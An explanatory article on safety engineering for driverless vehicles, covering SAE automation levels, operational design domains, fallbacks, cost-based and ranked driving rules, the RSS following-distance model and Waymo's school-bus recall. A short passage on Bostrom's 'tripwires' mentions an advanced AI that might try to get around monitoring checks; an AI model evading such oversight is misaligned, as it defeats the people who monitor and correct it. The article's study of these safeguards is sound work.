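# Operational Design Domains, Tripwires and Human Supervision in Narrow Autonomous Systems

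## What a narrow autonomous system is and how four safety methods divide the work

A narrow autonomous system is a machine that carries out one kind of task without moment-to-moment human control. Robotaxis are the best-known example. Engineers combine four methods to keep such machines safe: specifying what the machine should aim for, limiting the conditions in which it may operate, building in monitors that trigger a preset response, and having people supervise it.

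A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving only in June 2026. The rules require manufacturers to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

The vocabulary is older, and most of it comes from the standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, still cited the 2021 edition in a rule proposal of March 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). J3016 avoids the word "autonomous", on the grounds that even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. The word is still common, and here it means only that nobody steers from moment to moment.

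### A shuttle in a town centre

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers around a town centre. Its makers have mapped every street it uses. It runs only in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, and on roads with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. The passengers have no part in the driving. Restrictions like these are ordinary. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, only during the day and at no more than 25 mph.

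At 50 km/h the shuttle covers 13.9 metres a second. Its driving software runs in a loop, and if the loop repeats ten times a second, the shuttle travels about 1.4 metres between decisions. Suppose a woman walks up to the kerb 30 metres ahead. On each pass through the loop, cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw data, and perception software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian". Prediction software then estimates how likely each object is to take various actions over the next few seconds. It might give an 80% chance that the woman waits and a 20% chance that she steps out. The planner generates many possible paths and speeds, discards those that break a fixed rule, gives each of the others a penalty for risk, delay and discomfort, and picks the one with the lowest penalty. A controller then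 converts the plan into steering and braking.

SAE International calls this work the dynamic driving task. It consists of steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It does not include choosing where and when to go. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only for a moment, after which the driver carries on.

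Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules, are used mostly in the early stages of the loop. Nobody has managed to write rules that describe what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so perception relies on neural networks, and prediction often does too. Designs differ most in planning. Some developers train a single network to go from sensor data straight to a path, others keep the planner largely rule-based, and mixtures are common. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in November that the next version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, will combine models trained on large volumes of driving data with deterministic, rule-based safety systems.

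Engineers can't determine a learned component's limits by reading its code. They have to find them by testing, and tests cover only some of the situations the component could encounter. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the component's training data. It might be a pedestrian in a carnival costume or a street under the first snow of the year. The component will still produce an answer, which may be wrong even if its confidence score is high.

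### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the person and the machine share the work.

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who provides the fallback | Limited to certain conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
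| 1: Driver assistance | Human and system (the system does one of the two) | Human | Human | Yes |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Human | Human | Yes |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Human, when alerted | Yes |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | No |

The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver supervises the whole time, even with both hands off the wheel. A Level 3 user may stop watching but must remain able to respond to an alert, which SAE International compares to responding to a fire alarm without having watched it. At Level 4 nobody has to respond. A Level 4 car might still prompt its passenger to drive when the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep the car stops safely by itself. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, describes the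 difference as whether a person may need to drive "in order to maintain safety" or only "in order to reach your destination".

The shuttle is a Level 4 system, as are Waymo's robotaxis according to *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation ...* (Božović, 2026). A higher level does not mean better technology. Airport people movers on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades because hardly anything can get in their way, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder problem. The manufacturer assigns the level, which records a design intention rather than how well the system performs. So a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 during tests in which a person sits at the wheel ready to brake.

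### The operating domain and the way out of it

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including roads, places, speeds, weather, light and traffic. Standards bodies have published taxonomies of these conditions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) treats the ODD as a subset of everything a vehicle could meet on the road, and stresses that it is specific to one system. Changing the sensors changes the ODD. The shuttle has a single ODD made up of several conditions, which must all hold at once. A clear night is therefore outside its ODD, as is a dry afternoon on a 70 km/h road.

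Why draw the line at light rain? Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, traces such limits to two sources: what the sensors and perception software can make out, and what the vehicle can physically do. Braking shows the physical side. A vehicle at speed *v* that reacts after a delay *t* and then slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. Take 50 km/h and a delay of half a second. With illustrative braking rates of 7 m/s² on a dry road, 5 m/s² on a wet one and 1 m/s² on ice, the shuttle needs about 21, 26 and 103 metres. Rain costs it five metres, which a cautious planner can allow for. On ice it could not stop for the woman at the kerb even if it saw her perfectly. As for the sensors, Hawkins mentions that cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. That should worry the shuttle's makers, since "daylight" includes a low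 winter sun.

Technology does not explain every boundary. SAE International notes that a company may also set one for business reasons, such as expected revenue.

Domain exit is the moment when conditions no longer lie within the ODD. A fallback is whatever takes over after a domain exit or a failure that stops the system from driving reliably. At Level 3, the fallback is a person. At Level 4, the ADS must itself bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. For example, if one of its computers fails, the shuttle might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and summon help.

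What counts as "minimal" risk depends on the circumstances. If the vehicle has nowhere to pull over, stopping in its lane can count. Draft guidance on the UN rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, but how the vehicle gets there depends on the situation and the system.

### Supervision from inside and from a distance

People supervise automated vehicles either from inside the vehicle or remotely. Inside, a safety driver watches the system and takes over when necessary. Developers rely on safety drivers mainly during testing. Without a safety driver, supervision has to be remote.

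In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle while its ADS continues to drive. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. An assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and SAE International does not count this as automation. If the shuttle even occasionally needed a remote driver to get it out of trouble, it would be a Level 3 system.

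### What each method is for

Suppose the shuttle's makers set the planner's penalty for delay too high, so the shuttle passes cyclists with only 60 centimetres to spare. The weather is fine, the street is on the map and every sensor works, so neither a domain limit nor a hardware check would prevent this. The makers need to fix the objective specification, which defines, through rules, penalties or training data, what the system should do and which aim takes priority when aims conflict.

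A shuttle with well-designed goals can still slide through an icy crossing. Bounding the domain guards against failures caused by unsuitable settings by keeping the vehicle out of conditions that its makers know it cannot handle or have never tested.

Conditions also change during a trip. Drizzle gets heavier, mud covers a lens, or a brake caliper starts to drag and pulls the vehicle to the left. A runtime monitor is meant to detect such changes by checking the system or its surroundings during operation. Human supervision covers the remaining cases, in which the machine has detected a problem it cannot resolve. Unannounced roadworks are a typical example. The shuttle stops, and a remote assistant sends it a new path around them.

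In practice, the methods' roles overlap. A safety driver who dislikes how the shuttle passes cyclists will brake and complain afterwards, and so may catch a wrong aim before anyone has looked at the cost function.

### "Tripwire" and "monitor"

The term "tripwire", as used here, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI far more capable than people, uses it for mechanisms that automatically detect and react to "containment failure or attempted transgression". One reader's notes on the book, *From: Superintelligence*, describe diagnostic tests that run constantly, possibly without the AI's knowledge, and shut the AI down at signs of suspicious behaviour.

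A tripwire is a runtime monitor with a threshold fixed in advance and a response that follows when the threshold is crossed. Vehicle engineers mostly use the broader word "monitor", which SAE International applies to nearly any real-time sensing and processing of data, by a person or a machine, that helps to operate a vehicle. For example, a display of rainfall in a control room is only a monitor, but adding a rule that the shuttle must pull over once rainfall passes a set rate creates a tripwire.

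Bostrom was thinking of a system that might try to get around the check. Rain cannot try to evade a rain sensor, which makes the vehicle engineer's task easier in one important way but makes the method harder to apply to general-purpose AI. Writers on AI policy have since broadened the meaning of "tripwire" again. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) discussed "tripwire capabilities", meaning abilities of an AI model that would oblige its developer to put stronger safeguards in place.

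### Why no method works alone

A domain limit is useless if its exit goes undetected. Hawkins accordingly asks for evidence of three things: that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. These work as a chain. Suppose rain exceeds the shuttle's limit during a trip 40 times a year, the monitor detects 95% of those occasions, and the fallback succeeds in 99% of the cases that the monitor detects. The shuttle then drives on in heavy rain twice a year, and on top of that its fallback fails about 0.4 times. A perfect fallback would still leave the two missed exits. Raising detection to 99% would cut the total from 2.4 to 0.8. (An undetected exit is not a crash. It means that passengers are riding in conditions for which nobody has shown the shuttle to be safe.)

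The dependence also runs the other way. A monitor needs a measurable boundary to check against, so "light rain" needs a numerical limit. Remote assistance usually begins with a request from the vehicle, so if the perception software mistakes a trench for a shadow, the shuttle sends no request and the assistant does not learn of the trench. The fallback depends on the objective specification to determine whether the shuttle should stop at once in its lane or drive another 200 metres to a lay-by when the rain limit is crossed. SAE International allows an ADS to operate briefly outside its ODD during a fallback, so the makers should leave some margin when they set the limit.

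SAE International leaves the ADS to determine whether a temporary change, such as a short stretch of faded lane markings, calls for a fallback. The same system must therefore stay within the boundary and determine whether it has crossed it. If the perception software and the monitor use the same camera, dirt on that camera can make both fail together.

For this reason a maker has to show that the combination is safe, not just the parts. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The new UN rules also require makers to keep monitoring and reporting performance after release. When a defect is found on American roads, the maker may have to issue a software recall, which means reporting the defect to NHTSA and fixing it by changing the software or the limits of operation, often without vehicles returning to a workshop.

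## Specifying what the system should do and which aim comes first

The hypothetical shuttle passed cyclists with 60 centimetres to spare because its makers had set one number in its cost function too high, not because a part was broken. Every driving system needs a statement of what it should aim for and which aim gives way when two conflict. Developers express this as a weighted sum of costs, a ranked list of rules, temporal logic formulas, or recordings of human driving for a network to copy, and many systems combine these methods.

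### Adding up costs

The shuttle's planner minimises a weighted sum of penalties, multiplying each one by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the shuttle comes up behind a cyclist in a narrow street. Its makers want it to leave a gap of 1.5 metres when it overtakes, but there is room for only 0.6. They have set the weights at 100 points for each metre missing from the gap and 3 points for each second of delay.

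| Option | Missing gap | Delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 0.9 m | 0 s | 90 |
| Follow a cyclist who turns off after 20 s | 0 m | 20 s | 60 |
| Follow a cyclist who turns off after 40 s | 0 m | 40 s | 120 |

The shuttle waits behind a cyclist on a short street but squeezes past on a long one, because a delay of more than 30 seconds is penalized more heavily than passing without enough clearance. Nobody wrote a rule allowing this, and tests would never reveal it on streets where cyclists turn off within 30 seconds.

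The makers could raise the penalty for each metre missing from the gap to 1,000 points. The shuttle would then follow for up to five minutes before squeezing past. But a gap one centimetre too small would add only 10 points, and the shuttle would still accept that to save four seconds. However high the penalty is set, a long enough delay will outweigh it. Some of these trades are sensible, since few passengers would want to crawl along for five minutes over one centimetre.

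### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the ranked alternative used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives a number to every possible outcome, meaning the whole course of events, including the movements of everyone nearby. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. The rules have an order of priority, and outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly.

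When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and uses the next one only to break a tie. If the gap to the cyclist ranks above delay, the shuttle stays behind the cyclist, even for 40 minutes.

Each rule still needs a numerical measure of how badly it is broken, because the vehicle may have to break one. If a speed-limit rule recorded only "kept" or "broken", a car that was already speeding could not improve its score by slowing down, so Censi and colleagues count the time spent over the limit. For collisions with people, they measure the kinetic energy transferred to the person, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

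A strict ranking has the opposite fault to a weighted sum, since a millimetre of missing clearance outweighs any delay. Rulebooks partly address this by letting developers give two rules the same rank and add them up with weights, or leave two rules unranked against each other. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane. The vehicle can wait behind it, pass close by within the lane, or cross the lane marking and pass with plenty of room. If "do not get stuck" ranks highest and developers have not ranked clearance against lane keeping, both ways of passing beat waiting and neither beats the other. Ranking lane keeping higher makes the vehicle pass close by, and ranking clearance higher makes it cross the marking. Censi and colleagues ran both rankings on their test car's planner and got those two paths.

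In another of their experiments, the order of aims determined which lane the planner chose. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when the planner was made to detect two vehicles that had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching slowly. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When collisions for which it would be at fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact was harder but the other vehicle was at fault for driving against the traffic.

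A rulebook lets people see such a choice before anyone is hurt, but the choice may still be wrong. Censi and colleagues wanted regulators to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. Their production code had about 15 rules for a limited operating domain, but they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

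### Traffic law as logic

Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, which suits traffic law because so much of it concerns the order of events. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, and must stay stopped until the signals end. Let *p* mean "the vehicle has stopped for a school bus", *q* "the bus's signals are active" and *h* "the vehicle is standing still". The duty to stay stopped is then

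always ((*p* and *q*) → (*h* until not *q*)).

A program can check a planned path against this formula, and a theorem prover can sometimes show that a controller will never break it. To write the formula, the makers must also decide details that a statute may leave to common sense, such as how close a stopped car must be to the bus to count as having stopped for it.

Censi and colleagues point out that a car often cannot satisfy all its rules at once. When it cannot, a specification that requires every logical formula to be true rejects every available path and gives the planner no basis for choosing a small violation over a fatal one. Their rulebooks therefore rank the rules, and a temporal-logic formula can serve as one of them.

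The law also has an order of priority. For instance, a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light. In November 2026, Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that Waymo had issued a recall partly over junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

### Deriving a safe following distance

Some duties can be worked out from physics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, tried to do this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. Its rules require a car to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given rather than taken, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

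The rule against hitting anyone from behind gives a formula. Two cars drive in the same lane, in the same direction. The front car suddenly brakes, and the rear car needs some time to react. Define

- *v* and *u* as the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- ρ as the rear car's response time,
- *a* as the most the rear car might accelerate during that time,
- *b* as the braking that the rear car will at least apply afterwards,
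- *B* as the hardest braking that the rear car assumes the front car might apply.

During the response time the rear car may still be speeding up, so it covers up to *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ. Braking from that speed takes a further (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*. The front car, meanwhile, travels *u*² / 2*B* before it stops. The rear car stays clear if the gap at the start is at least the difference between the two distances:

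*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Comparing only the stopping points is enough to rule out an earlier collision, because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. *B* is larger than *b*, so once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped.

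The calculation is for two cars travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for 105 km/h.

| | 50 km/h | 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, during the response time | 7.2 m | 14.8 m |
| Rear car, braking | 27.7 m | 113.8 m |
| Front car, braking | −12.1 m | −53.2 m |
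| Safe distance | 22.8 m | 75.4 m |

The speed roughly doubles and the distance more than triples, because the braking terms grow with the square of the speed.

The model also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*. After that, it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start moving while the gap is unsafe. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. While the gap is safe, there is no collision. When it stops being safe, it is still just large enough for the prescribed response to end without contact. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof for this lengthwise direction in KeYmaera X, a program that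 checks proofs about moving systems, and turned the verified model into code for simulation.

RSS sets a limit within which a planner can pursue other aims, such as reaching a destination or driving smoothly. It also assigns blame for accidents, and a car that responds properly is not considered the cause. Censi and colleagues reproduced this idea in their rulebook by ranking at-fault collisions above the rest. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrote RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so that the consequences of its rules could be checked, but did not try to formalise traffic law in general.

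### Who chooses the numbers?

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *B*. The rear car cannot detect what brakes the car ahead has. Suppose it follows at the 22.8 metres calculated above for 50 km/h, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case, the rear car needs 2.4 metres more than it has and hits the stationary front car at about 16 km/h, even though it followed the model's rules.

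Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised this objection themselves. A higher *B* covers more real cars but makes the car drive more timidly. If *B* is infinite, the last term disappears and the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. At 105 km/h that requires a gap of 129 metres, which other drivers would fill at once. They concluded that regulators should fix the values.

The standard IEEE 2846 provides part of a specification for automated driving. An overview by IEEE (2022), the engineering association that publishes it, explains that the standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must contain in common driving situations. When the automated vehicle is behind another vehicle, the developer must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle can brake. Where a pedestrian may cross, the developer must assume limits on the pedestrian's speed, change of direction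 and reaction time. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

The standard requires these limits but doesn't give their values. At the time of the overview, its presenters knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. One was Germany's, that a vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². Using that figure raises the safe distances above from 23 to 25 metres and from 75 to 86 metres. Limits for pedestrians are harder to set. The working group's review of 30 documents found top speeds from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, which is about as fast as the best sprinters run. A shuttle that assumed everyone could move at the higher speed would have to allow for any person within 12 metres of its lane being in front of it one second later, and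 could hardly make progress through a town centre.

A companion document from IEEE (2024) offers methods for finding values that suit a given situation and for updating them as events unfold. IEEE also approved an amendment to the standard in 2025. With the standard and these additions, an engineer or a regulator can find out what a developer has assumed and dispute it, which is harder when the assumptions are buried in code. Someone still has to choose the values, such as how fast a pedestrian might run.

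### The school bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxi software because two of the software's aims were in the wrong order of priority. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account.

Waymo had designed its ADS to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses, but also to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals. The two aims caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intend to do. The new predictions sometimes led the ADS to classify a robotaxi that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The robotaxi then drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out or the lights were still flashing.

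The first known case came on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo found it through its own fleet monitoring. In October, its engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such events. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to issue the correction before the next regular release, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board, which had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

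Nobody noticed earlier that the two rules were in the wrong order because the order matters only when both apply at once. Until the August release, the prediction software seldom or never reported that the robotaxi was in the way during a stop for a school bus. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses in a term. If the "in the way" signal comes up in one encounter in 100,000, the fleet will probably get through the term without a violation. If an update raises that rate to one in 500, there will be about 20 violations, even though neither rule has changed. An update that made the predictions more accurate could also have this effect, for example by better detecting when the bus driver wants to pull out. Waymo did not report whether the new predictions were better or worse.

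To expose the problem, engineers would have had to make both conditions true at once and check which aim took priority. Testing each rule separately, or testing the predictions only for accuracy, would have missed it. With 15 rules there are 105 pairs to test, and with 200 there are 19,900, not counting combinations of three. A ranked list helps because an engineer can see which of two rules takes priority without waiting for the situation to arise. Waymo has not disclosed whether its planner uses ranks, weights or something else, but it described the remedy as a change of priority, so that the ADS no longer puts moving out of the way above staying stopped for the bus.

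The fix did not end the incidents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the work complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented six. St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo replied it had received no school bus citations since March.

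The later incidents do not prove that the priority was still wrong. In one, on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told the vehicle that the bus had no active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). No ranking of rules guards against that error. But Waymo has had problems with priorities since then. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed its robotaxis' entries into motorway construction zones partly to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards.

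### When there is no rule to read

Waymo could describe its fault in terms of two aims because engineers had designed those aims. A network trained end to end to turn sensor data directly into a path may contain no separate aims that engineers could rank.

The simplest way to train such a network is to have it imitate human drivers. The developer records their driving and adjusts the network until its planned paths are close to theirs, often by minimising the average distance between the two. In that average, a path 30 centimetres too close to a cyclist counts the same as one 30 centimetres too close to the kerb. The network can also learn drivers' bad habits. Five other vehicles passed the stopped school bus in Austin on that January morning, and a network trained on enough drivers like them would learn to do the same.

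Researchers have therefore begun to add explicit scores to imitation. A common one comes from *NAVSIM*, a benchmark that Dauner and colleagues published in 2024. It gives a planned path up to 5 points for progress, 5 for keeping enough time before a possible collision and 2 for comfort, then divides the total by 12. The score drops to zero if the vehicle causes a crash with another road user or leaves the drivable area, so no amount of progress makes up for either failure. But progress can make up for a lack of safety margin. A comfortable path that makes full progress with no margin scores 7/12, the same as a comfortable path that keeps the margin but makes no progress.

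In *AutoVLA* (2025), Zhou and colleagues used this score as a reward. They first trained their network on recorded driving, then had it generate its own paths and adjusted it to favour those that scored well. This second stage does not directly train the network on anything the score leaves out. The original benchmark had no term for red lights, and a second version added one in 2025.

NVIDIA took another approach in 2025 with *Alpamayo-R1*, a network that outputs written reasons along with its planned path. Part of its training reward depends on whether the two agree, so it loses reward if the reason is "stopping for the school bus" but the path continues past the bus. An engineer can then read a stated aim, but because the agreement is learned, it may fail on an unfamiliar street.

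Developers can also keep the rules outside the network. The overview of IEEE 2846 gives the example of a separate component that checks a planner's paths against the assumptions of a safety model. The check works even if nobody understands the planner, but it needs its own description of the scene. RSS needs the distance and speed of the car ahead, which radar can measure. A rule about school buses needs something that can recognise a school bus and tell whether its lights are flashing, which will almost certainly be another learned component.

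## Writing down the operating domain and enforcing it

A limit on the operating domain is useless if the vehicle cannot tell when it applies, just as a rule about school buses is useless to a vehicle that cannot recognise one. The shuttle's makers have so far described its domain partly in loose terms such as "daylight" and "light rain", and have left out slopes, snow and fog. To set limits a vehicle can obey, engineers list the attributes of the surroundings that affect safety, set the permitted values of each, specify forbidden combinations, and check that something or someone can observe every limit on the road.

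### Listing the attributes

The makers can start from published standards. In August 2020 the British standards body BSI published PAS 1883, which BSI (2020) called the first taxonomy for specifying the ODD of an automated driving system. It contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) then made PAS 1883 a guide to applying ISO 34503.

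ISO sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions, signs and school zones. It includes traffic lights and movable bridges, which change colour or open but stay where they are. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, particles in the air and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each group divides into finer attributes, and a maker who lists a general attribute claims that the system can handle everything under it. If the shuttle's makers write "rain", they claim that it can drive through a cloudburst. In ISO's example, a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, so its makers should specify that limit. Likewise, makers who name a zone include everything inside it except what they explicitly exclude.

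OpenODD is a machine-readable format for ODDs. ASAM (2025), an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. Engineers can write an ODD as a structured text file or a spreadsheet and convert one into the other. A setting in OpenODD determines how an ODD treats attributes that its makers don't mention. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), restrictive mode excludes anything unspecified, permissive mode includes it, and makers can choose the mode for each attribute. For example, a permissive ODD that does not mention road types allows every type of road.

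### A region in the space of conditions

Shakeri gives the formal version. Let the attributes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ take their values from the sets *D*₁ to *D*ₙ. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all possible combinations:

OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ

A specification consists of statements *S*₁ to *S*ₖ, each of which is true or false of a given combination *x*. The ODD contains the combinations for which all of them are true:

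ODD = { *x* in OD : *S*₁(*x*) and *S*₂(*x*) and … and *S*ₖ(*x*) }

With three types of road, and pedestrians either present or absent, there are six combinations of conditions. The ODD of a system designed for motorways without pedestrians contains one of them. Including speed as an attribute makes the number of combinations infinite, but adds only one statement to the specification, such as "speed below 60 km/h".

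The conditions around the vehicle at a given moment form a single point, *c*, called the current operational domain. The vehicle is inside its ODD when *c* belongs to that set. ISO also defines a target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the system will be deployed. For the shuttle, these are the real conditions in the town centre, including snow. If a condition is in the target domain but outside the ODD, the makers know that it will occur and that the shuttle can't drive in it, so they need a plan for it. Andreas Richter of Volkswagen, quoted in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International (2026), said the industry is not always clear about the difference between an ODD, a taxonomy, a service area and a scenario.

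When each statement limits only one attribute, the ODD is a box. With two attributes, such as rainfall and slope, it is a rectangle bounded by the maximum of each. The conditions a vehicle can handle rarely form a box, because difficulties add up, and the corners where several attributes are near their limits at once may be unsafe. The ODD can exclude these corners by forbidding specific combinations of conditions.

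In *VeriODD*, Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025) show how to write such a cut for a parking assistant. The assistant may park on a surface with puddles or snow, and it may park on the shoulder of the road, but it may not park on a shoulder with puddles or snow. Their tool translates the written ODD into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true. When they entered a snow-covered space on the shoulder, the solver found that the formulas could not all be true, so the situation lay outside the ODD. The solver can also check the ODD itself for contradictions, without any current conditions. If one line required a speed below 40 km/h and another a speed above 50 km/h, it would find that no situation fits. It cannot detect that a permitted combination is dangerous, because it works only on the formulas it receives.

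### The shuttle's domain in ten lines

The makers' first draft might look like this.

| Attribute | Group | Permitted values | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Scenery | Mapped streets of the town centre | Satellite positioning and lidar, compared with the map |
| Posted speed limit | Scenery | Up to 50 km/h | Map and sign recognition |
| Slope | Scenery | Up to 10% | Map |
| Light | Environment | Sun at least 5° above the horizon | Clock and calendar |
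| Rainfall | Environment | Below 2.5 mm an hour | Rain sensor |
| Snowfall | Environment | None | Cameras and weather service |
| Visibility | Environment | At least 100 m | Cameras and lidar |
| Data connection | Environment | Working link to remote assistance | Signal test |
| Other road users | Dynamic | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians; no processions | Perception software and events calendar |
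| Own speed | Dynamic | Up to 50 km/h | Wheel sensors |

A minimum sun angle now replaces the vague "daylight", which excludes times when the sun is lowest and glare is likely to interfere with the cameras. At London's latitude, it also limits service to about six hours on the shortest day of the year.

The makers forgot to include the road surface in the draft. On a January morning, the sky could be clear and the sun high enough, but meltwater from the day before could have frozen across a shaded street. These conditions would satisfy every line of the table, yet the shuttle would need about five times as far to stop on the ice as on a dry road. Road surface is on ISO's list, so the makers would have found the omission by comparing the draft with that list.

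Adding "no ice" is not enough, because the shuttle may be unable to detect ice. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), published by DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, states that the system must be able to measure and observe each attribute or, failing that, something outside the vehicle must do so. It also states that attributes the system cannot detect do not belong in the ODD. For ice, that advice would be dangerous in permissive mode, where deleting the limit allows the shuttle to drive on ice. The makers would do better to choose a measurable substitute, such as an air temperature above 3 °C, or to have someone inspect the shaded streets before the first departure. The temperature limit is cheaper, but it would keep the shuttle in its depot on many cold days when the roads are dry.

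A real system, Ford's Level 2 driver assistance BlueCruise, had a similar gap. On 3 March 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in hands-free mode ran into two stationary cars at 72 mph in a motorway work zone in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. The zone had a 45 mph limit, narrowed lanes and little shoulder. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the road's curve and narrowed lanes were still within BlueCruise's geographic domain, and that Ford had not designed the system to adapt to work zones, for instance by reducing speed. The missing attribute was not the only factor, since the driver was impaired and probably using a phone.

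The shuttle's table also permits a combination that it should forbid. Suppose the perception software reliably detects pedestrians from 30 metres away. A 10% descent takes about 1 m/s² off the shuttle's braking, which gives these stopping distances from 50 km/h, again with a delay of half a second:

| | Level road | 10% descent |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 21 m | 23 m |
| Wet | 26 m | 31 m |

The shuttle stops in time on a dry slope or a wet, level road, but on a wet descent it stops a metre too late. ISO handles such cases by making one limit depend on another, such as allowing a vehicle 70 km/h in dry weather but 40 km/h in rain. At 40 km/h the shuttle needs 21 metres to stop on the wet descent, so the makers could add the limit "no more than 40 km/h on wet slopes steeper than 5%".

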